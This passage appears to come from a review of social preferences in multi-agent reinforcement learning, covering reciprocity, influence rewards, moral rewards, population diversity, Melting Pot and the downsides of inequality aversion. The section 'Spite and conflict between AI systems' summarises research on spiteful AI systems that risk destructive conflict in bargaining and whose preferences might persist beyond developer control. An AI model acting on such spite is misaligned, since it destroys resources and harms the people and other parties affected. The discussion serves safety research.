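The preferences described so far depend on who receives what. A reciprocal agent responds to how others behave. The classic example is tit-for-tat, a hand-written strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, it gives these totals:

| Partner | Tit-for-tat earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another tit-for-tat player | 30 | 30 |
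| Always defects | 9 | 14 |

An unconditional altruist would earn 0 against the same defector, while the defector would earn 50. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round, and it makes cooperation profitable for a selfish partner.

An agent can easily copy its partner's move when there are only two moves, but in a sequential social dilemma it first has to work out whether a long series of actions amounts to cooperation. In an early solution, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained one policy to maximize the total reward and another to maximize the agent's own. Their agent started with the first policy, used simulations of the game to judge whether its partner was defecting, and switched between the policies accordingly.

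Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted agents that could reciprocate by degrees and learn to do so during play. They trained two kinds together. "Innovators" were purely selfish, and "imitators" received an extra intrinsic reward for being as nice as the innovator:

intrinsic reward = − (niceness of imitator − niceness of innovator)²

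In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for instance as how much waste an agent had recently cleaned. In the other, each imitator learned it, using a network that estimated how much reward the imitator could expect in the innovator's current situation and after each action the innovator might take. The niceness of an action was the second estimate minus the first. The imitator added up these scores, giving older actions less weight, so it forgave in time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner's cooperation raises an agent's payoff from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 5, so the network would learn to score cooperating as nice.

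This measure requires the innovator's observations and actions, but only the imitator's own rewards. The imitator applies the same network to its own behaviour, which makes sense only if both agents have the same actions and payoffs. Eccles and colleagues therefore exclude games in which the players have unequal positions.

The first test was a two-player game called Coins. Picking up any coin earns 1, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Pairs with an imitator earned more than selfish pairs. The learned network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the partner's coin and almost exactly 0 to taking one's own. Neither version cooperated as fully as Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents, perhaps because a gradual response to defection is a less clear signal than an abrupt change of policy.

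In Cleanup and Harvest, Eccles and colleagues grouped one innovator with four imitators. Groups with either kind of imitator earned higher collective returns than selfish groups. In a typical Cleanup episode, the innovator went to clean the river from time to time and several imitators joined it. The innovator had learned to clean for purely selfish reasons, because if it free rode, the imitators would too, and everyone, including the innovator, would get fewer apples. Its cooperation depended on the imitators, since cleaning soon declined when Eccles and colleagues let copies of a cooperative innovator continue to learn without them.

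Unlike an inequality-averse agent, a reciprocal agent has no reason to react to another agent that is ahead only through luck, but it will respond to selfish behaviour even from an agent that remains poor.

Reciprocity is hard to direct at a single defector in a larger group. In a group of five, an agent that stops cleaning to punish the one that did not clean also punishes the three that did. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) keeps to two players for this reason, since only one partner could then have defected. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for testing agents, includes a more measured form of reciprocity. Each agent remembers a limited number of its partners' recent actions, increases its sanctions if they keep defecting, and reduces them when they cooperate again.

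Agents may also learn reciprocity without having it built in. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), populations of agents learned how to respond to a partner's last move. They ended up defecting unconditionally when they all learned at the same speed, but when their speeds differed, they arrived at generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection, and earned nearly the best possible payoffs. Some populations may therefore not need a built-in disposition, though here the result depended on differences in learning speed, which a designer might not control.

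### A reward for influencing others

The agents of Jaques and colleagues, which outscored inequality-averse ones in Cleanup and Harvest, earn their intrinsic reward by changing what others do. At each step, the agent considers the other actions it might have taken and estimates how its companion would have responded to each. The reward is the distance between two sets of probabilities:

influence = D( companion's next action, given what the agent did ‖ companion's next action, averaged over what the agent might have done )

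D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the companion would have behaved the same way regardless.

This formula includes neither other agents' rewards nor any notion of cooperation. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, neither player can affect the other's choice, so the influence reward is zero and the agent defects. Suppose a companion moves second and copies the agent's choice 90% of the time. If the agent cooperates and defects equally often, both actions earn an influence reward of 0.37. But if it already cooperates 90% of the time, the reward favours defecting, which earns 1.24 compared with 0.03 for cooperating, because the rarer action changes the companion's behaviour more. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways.

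In Jaques and colleagues' games, the influence reward mostly worked through communication. One influencer in Cleanup moved only when it was going after an apple, so a companion could infer from its movements that there was an apple outside the companion's own view, and had good reason to react. In a second experiment, agents sent explicit messages and received the influence reward when those messages changed others' behaviour. Agents that were influenced more by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. A companion that is free to ignore messages will generally respond only to useful ones. Jaques and colleagues note that this may depend on repeated meetings, because an agent that never meets the same companions again loses nothing by lying to them.

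The first experiment gave agents access to one another's policies. In a third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions by watching them, and agents trained with the method still did better than ordinary selfish agents. A preference for influence thus needs less private information than most social preferences. But it does not itself favour fair or even beneficial outcomes, so the designer has to rely on the game being one where influence and cooperation go together.

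### Rewards based on moral theories

A designer can also reward an agent for acting morally according to some definition of morality. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses five such definitions, each a deliberately simple version of a philosophical idea. Unlike the agents above, these agents receive only the moral reward, so their own payoff affects their reward only if the definition includes it.

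- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both players' payoffs.
- **Rule-based (deontological):** −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0.
- **Equality as a virtue:** 1 minus the gap between the two payoffs divided by their sum.
- **Kindness as a virtue:** 5 for cooperating, and otherwise 0.
- **Mixed virtues:** the average of equality and kindness, with kindness scaled down to a maximum of 1.

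These give the following rewards in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The rule-based row assumes that the partner repeats its move from the previous round.

| Agent | Cooperates with a cooperator | Defects against a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Defects against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Rule-based | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
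| Kindness | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian agent is a prosocial agent with equal weights. Unlike an inequality-averse agent, the equality agent has no term for its own payoff, so it gets the same reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation. The rule-based agent is not penalized for defecting against a defector, but it gains nothing by doing so and therefore, unlike tit-for-tat, has no incentive to retaliate.

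Tennant and colleagues paired these agents and a selfish one in every combination. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, using Q-learning to learn from the previous round's moves, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. They used slightly different payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 2 and 1) and also tested Chicken and Stag Hunt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, rule-based, kind and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another, but a selfish partner exploited all four in every run. The equality agent always defected against the selfish agent, which protected it from exploitation. However, two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half of their runs, and the equality agent exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20% of runs. Longer training slowly led the equality agent to cooperate, so some of this behaviour came from incomplete learning. After the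 same amount of training, though, agents rewarded for equality produced less equality than agents rewarded for kindness or for following the rule.

How badly the moral agents fared against selfish partners depended on the dilemma. In Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst result, selfish partners exploited the four cooperative types in just over half of runs. In Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, selfish partners cooperated with them more than half the time.

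These results do not count directly against inequality aversion, since the Fehr–Schmidt formula includes the agent's own payoff and so favours 3 each over 1 each. But they show that agents following a rule can sustain cooperation without any information about rewards. The rule-based agent needs to know only what its partner did last time, and the kind agent doesn't need even that. Instead, the designer has to decide in advance which actions count as cooperating, which is easy with two labelled moves and much harder in a world like Harvest.

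None of these moral agents both cooperated reliably and protected itself against a selfish partner. Tennant and colleagues left to future work a rule that requires agents to punish defectors. They have since studied larger mixed groups in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*. Researchers have also used similar moral rewards to fine-tune language models.

### The dispositions side by side

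The last column describes how an agent behaves in the prisoner's dilemma when its disposition is strong enough to stop it from exploiting a cooperator. The exception is influence, which does not guarantee this restraint at any strength.

| Disposition | What the agent compares | Information it needs | Does it punish? | Treatment of a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | Its own rewards with each other agent's | Others' rewards, or estimates of them | Yes, if it dislikes being behind and can impose fines | Defects in return |
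| Prosocial or utilitarian reward | Nothing; it adds rewards together | Others' rewards, or estimates of them | No | Keeps cooperating |
| Social value orientation, target angle | The division of reward with a target | Others' average reward | It has a motive to at 45°, none at 90° | Defects in return at 45°, cooperates at 90° |
| Social value orientation, weighted sum | Nothing; the angle sets the weights | Others' average reward | No | Keeps cooperating |
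| Altruism and fairness combined | The balance of future rewards, as well as their size | Everyone's later rewards during training | Rarely | Depends on the fairness coefficient |
| Learned reciprocity | Its own niceness with its partner's | The partner's observations and actions | Yes, by withholding cooperation | Defects until the partner cooperates again |
| Influence | A companion's likely action with and without its own | Others' actions | Only if that brings influence or reward | Depends on the game |
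| Rule against betraying a cooperator | Its own move with its partner's last move | The partner's last move | No | Free to defect, but cooperated in the experiments |
| Equality as the only reward | The gap in payoffs with their sum | Both payoffs | Only by defecting in return | Defects in return |
| Kindness | Nothing | Which actions count as cooperating | No | Keeps cooperating |

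## How individual dispositions produce group behaviour

How an agent treats a single partner does not determine how well a group of such agents will do. McKee and colleagues found that in Cleanup, even when a group's agents are selfless, a few members can still end up with most of the apples. Psychologists have similarly found that able members do not guarantee an able team among humans.

### Collective intelligence in human groups

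In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley and colleagues (2010) defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. They borrowed their method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, g, typically accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores. Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor, c, in groups.

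In one study, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements together and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and one factor accounted for 43% of the variation. Each group then played checkers against a computer. A group's score on the factor, called c, correlated at 0.52 with its checkers result, while its members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. A second study of 152 groups, which ended with an architectural design problem, found a factor of about the same size. Intelligence predicted how well people did the design problem alone, but a group's average intelligence did not significantly predict how well the group did it.

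Groups scored higher on c when their members were better at reading emotions from pictures of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and when members shared speaking turns more evenly (c had a correlation of −0.41 with the variance in speaking turns). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the emotion test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

Researchers still disagree about whether c, a general factor of collective intelligence, exists. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a single factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro object in *High-performing teams* (2024) that this analysis included only studies by the team that conducted it. An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie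 and Hester, 2021), found that every attempt by independent researchers to reproduce the factor had at least partly failed, while every attempt involving Woolley or an affiliated co-author had succeeded.

That review found that performance on separate tasks had a correlation of 0.26 with c and 0.06 with average intelligence. But the second figure came from only five samples, and three earlier reviews had put it at 0.28 on average. In experiments by Bates and Gupta, the members' average intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, many people score near the maximum on the emotion test, so it may not distinguish well between them.

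The corresponding claim for AI is that small biases in individual agents can decide whether a group succeeds. Wang and colleagues call these "inductive biases for cooperation", built-in leanings that affect what an agent learns. The human research supports this claim only loosely, because it mostly reports correlations, and equal speaking turns concern who contributes rather than who is rewarded. The teams also mostly worked towards a shared goal, whereas an agent in Cleanup gains by leaving the work to others. Experiments that change the agents' dispositions test the claim more directly.

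### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues compared populations whose agents all had the same social value orientation (a target angle for how reward should be divided) with populations whose agents had different ones. For each game, they trained 80 mixed populations of 30 agents each. They drew each population's angles from a bell curve with an average between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°, so most agents were fairly close to the average.

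| Population | Collective return, Harvest variant | Equality, Harvest variant | Collective return, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

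The Cleanup results fit the claim about small biases. Raising the average angle from 45° to 60° increased the return from almost nothing to 319, and another 15° increased it sixfold. The standard deviation at 60° was 335, larger than the average return, so populations with similar dispositions ended up with very different returns. In the Harvest variant, where even selfish agents can eat some apples, the return rose much more gradually.

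It is less clear that diversity caused the improvement. McKee and colleagues trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so the best mixed populations, which averaged 75°, cannot be compared with uniform ones at the same angle. At 45°, the Harvest return was 764 in mixed populations and 666 in uniform ones, a difference well within the variation between populations, and the Cleanup return was close to zero in both. Among mixed populations with high average angles, a wider spread of angles slightly raised the median return in Harvest but had no significant effect on it in Cleanup.

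McKee and colleagues concluded that mixed populations develop more "generalized" policies, by which they meant that agents had not become specialists that do the same job whoever they are with. They judged this by the median return, which stays low if a few agents take nearly all the reward. In Harvest, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. The agents met only members of their own population, so these figures do not show how they would behave with strangers.

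To see how the dispositions affected behaviour, the researchers watched one successful mixed population in each game for 100 episodes. In Harvest, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch and kept farther away from one another, which spread the harvesting over more patches. In Cleanup, these agents removed more waste and went to the river while apples were still in view, instead of waiting for the food to run out.

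In a follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) used the weighted-sum version of the preference to train agents with angles from −15°, which is slightly competitive, to 75° or 90°. These agents behaved very differently from one another, while selfish agents all behaved much alike. The researchers then froze the diverse agents and trained a new, selfish agent to do as well as it could against them. To test generalization, they paired the new agent with partners it had never met.

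The experiments used three games based on Stag Hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, and a fourth in which five players eat mushrooms that reward the eater, the others or everybody. Scores are averaged over the test situations and range from 0, the worst result of any agent tested, to 1, the best. Some agents also trained against earlier, less skilled versions of their partners.

| Game | Diverse partners | Diverse partners, with earlier versions | Selfish partners | Selfish partners, with earlier versions |
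|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.783 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.846 |

Training with diverse partners gave the best score only in Stag Hunt, and by just 0.02. In that game, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defected. Each of its training partners had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what the agent did, and defecting is the best reply to both. Such training gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a partner that plays tit-for-tat. The training partners had the varied dispositions, not the agent, so the scores are not evidence of how well an agent with its own social preference performs with unfamiliar partners.

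### Evolving a disposition

Wang and colleagues let their agents' dispositions evolve instead of setting them by hand. A very small neural network computed each agent's intrinsic reward from the recent rewards of all five players. Depending on its parameters, the network could reward an agent for other agents' gains, penalize it for them or ignore them. Agents learned to play through reinforcement learning, while a slower process copied the more successful networks and made small random changes to them.

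At first, each agent had its own network, and the network's success depended on how much reward that agent earned. When companions were chosen at random, groups in Cleanup did no better than groups without such networks, whose total return was about zero, and groups in Harvest did only moderately better than the 400 apples that agents get by eating as fast as they can.

Suppose an agent with a disposition to clean gives up 20 apples it would otherwise have had time to eat, and its cleaning produces 50 more, which its group of five shares equally. The agent gets 10 of those, so it loses 10 overall, while the group as a whole gains 30. If groups form at random, cleaners and non-cleaners benefit equally from other agents' cleaning, so non-cleaners earn more on average and selection removes the disposition. Yet each agent in a group of five cleaners would be 30 apples better off than in a group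 with none.

Wang and colleagues tried two solutions. One was to group agents with others that had recently been about as cooperative. In the example, a cleaner that meets only cleaners gains 30 apples and a non-cleaner that meets only non-cleaners gains nothing, so selection on individual reward favours cleaning. Grouping worked well, but only when agents also had reward networks. It also requires a reliable sign of how cooperative each agent is, which is often unavailable.

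The other solution was to give all five players in an episode the same reward network and to judge that network by the group's total return. The rest of each agent, including its policy for choosing actions, still competed on individual reward. Even when players were grouped at random, groups with shared networks performed as well as the groups sorted by cooperativeness and as Hughes and colleagues' inequality-averse agents. Selection had to act on groups because a cooperative disposition mostly benefits agents other than the one that has it.

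In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the evolved networks had two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference that also keeps others from taking too many apples. With evolution, the designer doesn't have to choose the weights, but someone still has to decide to measure success by the group's total and be able to apply that measure to every agent.

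### A few fixed fair agents among many others

A designer who controls only a few agents cannot select whole groups, but those few might still influence the rest if others copy successful behaviour. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in a mathematical model of the ultimatum game. The model has 100 simulated people who only make offers and 100 who only receive them, as employers and job applicants might. An offer is either fair (half the money) or low (a tenth), and receivers are either strict, refusing low offers, or lenient, accepting anything. The simulated people tend to copy others in the same role who earn more, while the AI agents never change their behaviour.

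Strict AI receivers worked much better than generous AI proposers at promoting fair offers. A proposer who makes a low offer keeps 0.9 if the receiver is lenient and gets nothing otherwise, while one who makes a fair offer always keeps 0.5. Fair offers therefore earn more on average when fewer than 5/9 of receivers (about 56%) are lenient, and each added strict agent moves the population toward that threshold. Generous proposers create no similar pressure, because strict and lenient receivers earn the same from them, and lenient receivers also profit from other proposers' low offers.

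A strict receiver acts as if it were strongly averse to being behind, and a generous proposer as if it were averse to being ahead. In Harvest, too, a single agent averse to being behind could discipline a whole group.

The number of agents needed depends on how strongly payoffs influence whom people copy. When people copied one another almost at random, a single strict receiver eventually made people fair in both roles, because others sometimes copied it and it never copied them. When people nearly always copied whoever earned more, Song and colleagues found that achieving this took at least 58 strict receivers, and that generous proposers alone had no effect. A third type of agent predicted how strict each receiver was and made fair offers only to strict ones. About eight of these agents were enough.

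Both thresholds look too low. With 58 strict agents and 100 lenient people, a low offer still earns 0.9 × 100/158 = 0.57 on average, more than a fair one. Under the model's payoffs, fair offers become the better choice only with more than 80 strict agents. If all the human proposers make low offers, being strict becomes the better choice only with more than 25 discriminating proposers. The results also don't show how soon people would change, because Song and colleagues measured how much time the population spends in each state over the very long run.

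The discriminating agents have other drawbacks. They rely on knowing in advance what each receiver will accept, and they promote fairness by giving lenient people a tenth of the money. They were also less dependable, with fairness prevailing almost completely in about half of the combinations of payoffs, numbers of agents and copying behaviour that Song and colleagues tried, compared with 88% for populations with generous proposers and strict receivers.

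### Cooperating with strangers

Most learning agents in these experiments played only with agents they had trained with, so good results may depend on habits the group developed together. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a suite of tests of whether agents can cope with unfamiliar ones. Developers train their agents in a game however they choose. The agents then play it, without further learning, alongside agents they have never met. The suite's first version had 21 games, including Cleanup and three forms of Harvest, and more than 80 test situations.

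Melting Pot tests agents both as visitors among many strangers and as residents who meet a few. Leibo and colleagues explain this design with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars, which may be a small minority on the road or the majority. A third test fills the game with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it. Groups with a fixed division of labour tend to fail this test. In Cleanup, for example, five copies of an agent that only eats would soon have no apples.

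Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of selfish agent and a prosocial version of each, which received the group's average reward instead of its own. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse with strangers. In Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial types did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in Cleanup, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. The strangers also usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents. The researchers conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

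They did not test inequality-averse agents, which would face an additional problem. Melting Pot lets developers reveal other players' rewards during training but not during the tests, so an agent that needs this information to choose its actions, as Hughes and colleagues' agents did, would have to act without it.

A high score in Melting Pot does not necessarily mean that an agent is good at cooperating. Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on the suite, which tested their agents in 51 situations the teams had not seen. The organizers reported that the winner used rules written by hand for particular games. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the entries' performance in situations that called for specific social abilities, such as reciprocity or following a convention, with their performance in situations that did not. The top entries owed much of their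 advantage to situations where these abilities were unnecessary. Some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at reciprocity and following conventions. These estimates are rough, because some abilities were tested in only a few situations and the labels for several abilities overlapped completely.

More recent work covers only parts of the problem. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) introduced an agent that predicts what its partner intends to do. It scored higher than the alternatives with three unfamiliar partners in a two-player version of Melting Pot's cooperative mining game, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would handle a temptation to defect. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest that applied a similar design to language-model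 agents, which had to work out what counted as cooperation in situations their developers had not seen.

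## Envy, waste and exploitation: when inequality aversion does harm

An agent that dislikes inequality can reduce it by helping those who have less or by harming those who have more. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiment in Harvest, agents that disliked being behind did the latter, and their fines reduced the average collective return to −1,935. Making an agent dislike only being ahead avoids this waste, but selfish partners can then exploit it, and competition may drive it out. Waste, exploitation and competition are the main objections to building inequality aversion into agents.

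### Preferring less for everyone

Suppose an agent with an aversion to being behind of α = 1 must choose between two outcomes:

| Payoffs (agent, other) | Penalty for being behind | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 5 | 1 × (5 − 3) = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The agent chooses 2 each, which leaves it 1 worse off and the other party 3 worse off. Any α above 0.5 leads to the same choice. A person with the average α of about 0.47 would narrowly accept the unequal outcome, but 40% of people in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population would refuse it.

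When there are two parties and the agent is behind, its utility equals

(1 + α) · own payoff − α · other's payoff

The minus sign means that the agent gains whenever the other party loses. If its own payoff stays at 2, an agent with even a tiny α would prefer the other to have 2 rather than 5. Destroying a payoff is often easier than producing one, as the fines in Harvest show. An agent that is behind may therefore have a motive to destroy wealth and an easy way to do it.

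The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a similar problem, the levelling-down objection, in the lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, since it would make them equal to the blind. Parfit's critics can answer that equality is only one value among several, and that the harm to the sighted far outweighs it. An inequality-averse agent cannot give this answer, because its formula places no value on the welfare of anyone ahead of it. Only its own payoff can outweigh its dislike of the gap. Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and which gives no reason to welcome a loss that helps nobody.

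### People who pay to destroy money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested whether people make such choices. They put 116 people in groups of four and let them win money by betting. In each group, the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet received larger stakes and then a gift, so they had about £11 on average while the other two had about £6. Each person could then pay 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound to destroy any of the others' money. Doing so earned them nothing, and because the decisions were anonymous and each group decided only once, nobody could build a reputation for toughness. Nearly two-thirds of the subjects paid to destroy money, and the average subject lost almost half of their winnings.

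The Fehr–Schmidt formula accounts for only part of this. If the poorest member of a group of four destroys £1 of someone else's money at a price of p pounds, the gap to that person narrows by £1, but paying the price widens the gap to all three others. The change in utility is

α/3 − p(1 + α)

This is positive if α is above 0.43 at a price of 10 pence, or above 3 at 25 pence. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70% of people in this position would destroy money at 10 pence and 10% would at 25 pence. Zizzo and Oswald found that the share of people who destroyed anything did not depend on the price, although the average amount destroyed was 44% lower at 25 pence than at the other prices.

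Another motive was fear of attack. One subject, who had received the gift and won the most money, expected the others to destroy that money and explained, "So I fried them first". In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo weakened this motive by carrying out the decision of only one randomly chosen person in each group. Almost half of the subjects still chose to destroy money, eliminating about 23% of the others' earnings, so fear of attack cannot be the whole explanation.

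Another motive was resentment of unearned advantages. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, the poorer subjects destroyed about one extra unit of money for every unit the target had received as a gift, and much less for each unit won by betting. The formula treats the two kinds of money alike. However, almost all the rich subjects had received gifts, so the experiment could not cleanly separate resentment of unfairness from resentment of wealth.

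### Spite and conflict between AI systems

The motive that leads people to destroy a few pounds in a laboratory could be dangerous in a powerful AI system. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 Center on Long-Term Risk post by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Its examples include a general wish to harm, vengefulness and hatred of a particular group. Aversion to being behind also fits the definition, because an agent with this aversion values the other party's losses in themselves when it is behind.

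Their argument begins with two AI systems bargaining without knowing how far the other will go. Either may risk a conflict to get better terms, and the main restraint is that conflict destroys resources. A spiteful agent is more willing to fight, because it minds the destruction less when some of the losses fall on its opponent, and it enjoys winning more because the loser ends up with less.

Suppose A can accept a settlement that gives it 4 and B 6, or start a conflict that leaves each of them with 3. A selfish agent settles. If A has α = 1, it values the settlement at 4 − 2 = 2 and the conflict at 3, so it fights and destroys 4 of the 10 units available. An inequality-averse agent is less dangerous than a purely spiteful one in one respect, because it does not want to make its opponent poorer once it is ahead.

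Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents will generally try to preserve them, so a spiteful preference might persist even if developers lost control of the system. They worry that training could produce spite by accident, for instance by rewarding agents for beating others rather than for doing well, or by having them imitate people who retaliate at their own expense. They suggest scoring agents on absolute performance and removing examples of such retaliation from the training data. A designer who adds an aversion to being behind would be deliberately introducing something close to the spite they want to prevent. They base their case on reasoning rather than experiments, and they are not confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals had already gone wrong.

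### Avoiding the waste

The simplest remedy is to set α to zero and keep only the aversion to being ahead. If β is below 1, this agent always gains when its own payoff rises and never loses when someone else's does, so it cannot prefer an outcome in which everyone has less. In the example above, it takes 3 and lets the other have 5.

The guarantee fails if the effective weight exceeds 1, which can happen in games with many steps even when β is small. An agent may then leave food uneaten even if nobody else will get it.

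Removing α also removes the motive to punish, which had protected the orchard in Harvest. A second remedy keeps that motive but applies α only to those who got ahead by defecting. The agent accepts 3 and 5 if the other party got its 5 by luck, but if the other party took its lead from a shared stock, the agent may give up some of its own payoff to reduce that lead. The poorer subjects in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment made a similar distinction when they singled out gifts, although the recipients had done nothing wrong.

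This version requires the designer to specify in advance what counts as defecting, whereas a major advantage of inequality aversion is that it does not. It also needs a limit on punishment. If a defection brings a gain of 2 and the others catch half of all defectors, a fine slightly above 4 makes defecting unprofitable. A larger fine is wasteful unless it makes up for defections that nobody notices.

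Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish when this deters others, without valuing the harm itself. They acknowledge that developers still need good tests to distinguish the two motives. Human behaviour is a poor model because people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. Training may not correct excessive punishment. If agents learn to cooperate because each threatens to defect forever after a single betrayal, they never carry out the threat during training. A punishment that is far too harsh therefore never lowers their reward, and they have no reason to unlearn it.

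### When selfish partners profit

An agent averse only to being ahead does not mind having less than its partner, so its own payoff is its only reason to stop the partner from taking more. A selfish partner that discovers this will take more. How much the partner gains depends on the game. The table shows the best response of an agent with α = 0 and β = 0.6 to a partner it knows to be selfish and stubborn. In this version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1.

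| Partner's behaviour | Agent's best response | Agent gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Defects in Chicken | Cooperate | 1 | 4 |
| Offers 1 out of 10 in the ultimatum game | Accept | 1 | 9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent can protect itself as soon as it recognizes a defector, because defecting in return earns it more. A selfish partner profits only while the agent still expects cooperation. In the other two games, the agent would lose its own payoff of 1 by resisting, so it gives in even when it knows exactly what its partner is doing.

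Aversion to being behind would prevent this. In Chicken, an agent with α above 1/3 would rather get nothing than be 3 behind, and in the ultimatum game, an agent with α above 0.125 would refuse an offer of one tenth of the money. The same aversion that leads an agent to destroy wealth also protects it from a partner that relies on its restraint.

Larger groups limit exploitation somewhat. In the earlier group project, each of four people can contribute a dollar that pays 40 cents to every member. An agent with α = 0 contributes alongside three others if its β is at least 0.6. If one of those three free rides, withholding the dollar puts the agent ahead of two people instead of three, so it contributes only if β is at least 0.9. With two free riders, no β below 1 is enough.

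One free rider can therefore exploit three strongly averse companions. It ends up with $2.20 and they get $1.20 each, whereas everyone would have had $1.60 with full cooperation. The three still do better than the $1 each would have kept if nobody had contributed. A second free rider would make cooperation collapse. This helps explain why the aversion worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

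### How far conditional cooperation helps

An agent could also stop caring about anyone who takes advantage of it, much as tit-for-tat responds to defection by defecting. In a prisoner's dilemma of more than two rounds, a partner that always defects against tit-for-tat scores lower than one that always cooperates. Exploiting the agent then benefits a partner only if they meet once or the partner knows which round is the last.

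The protection depends on the agent recognizing partners it has met before. A defector that can keep finding new partners, or return under a new name, collects 5 every time. Shared records of past behaviour would help, but someone would have to keep them accurate. Conditional cooperation is also sensitive to mistakes. If two agents copy each other and one defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round instead of 3. Forgiving an occasional defection ends the cycle, but it also lets a selfish partner defect occasionally without punishment. In larger groups, withdrawing cooperation also hurts those who did nothing wrong.

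Conditional cooperation therefore works well between two identifiable partners who expect to meet again, but poorly between strangers. With strangers, an agent has to act on its beliefs about them.

### Cooperation depends on beliefs

Hashidate argues that cooperation can depend more on what players believe about one another's altruism than on how altruistic they are. Consider a player in the prisoner's dilemma who values outcomes at its own payoff plus a times the other's, and who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is worth

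q · 3(1 + a) + (1 − q) · 5a

and defecting is worth

q · 5 + (1 − q)(1 + a)

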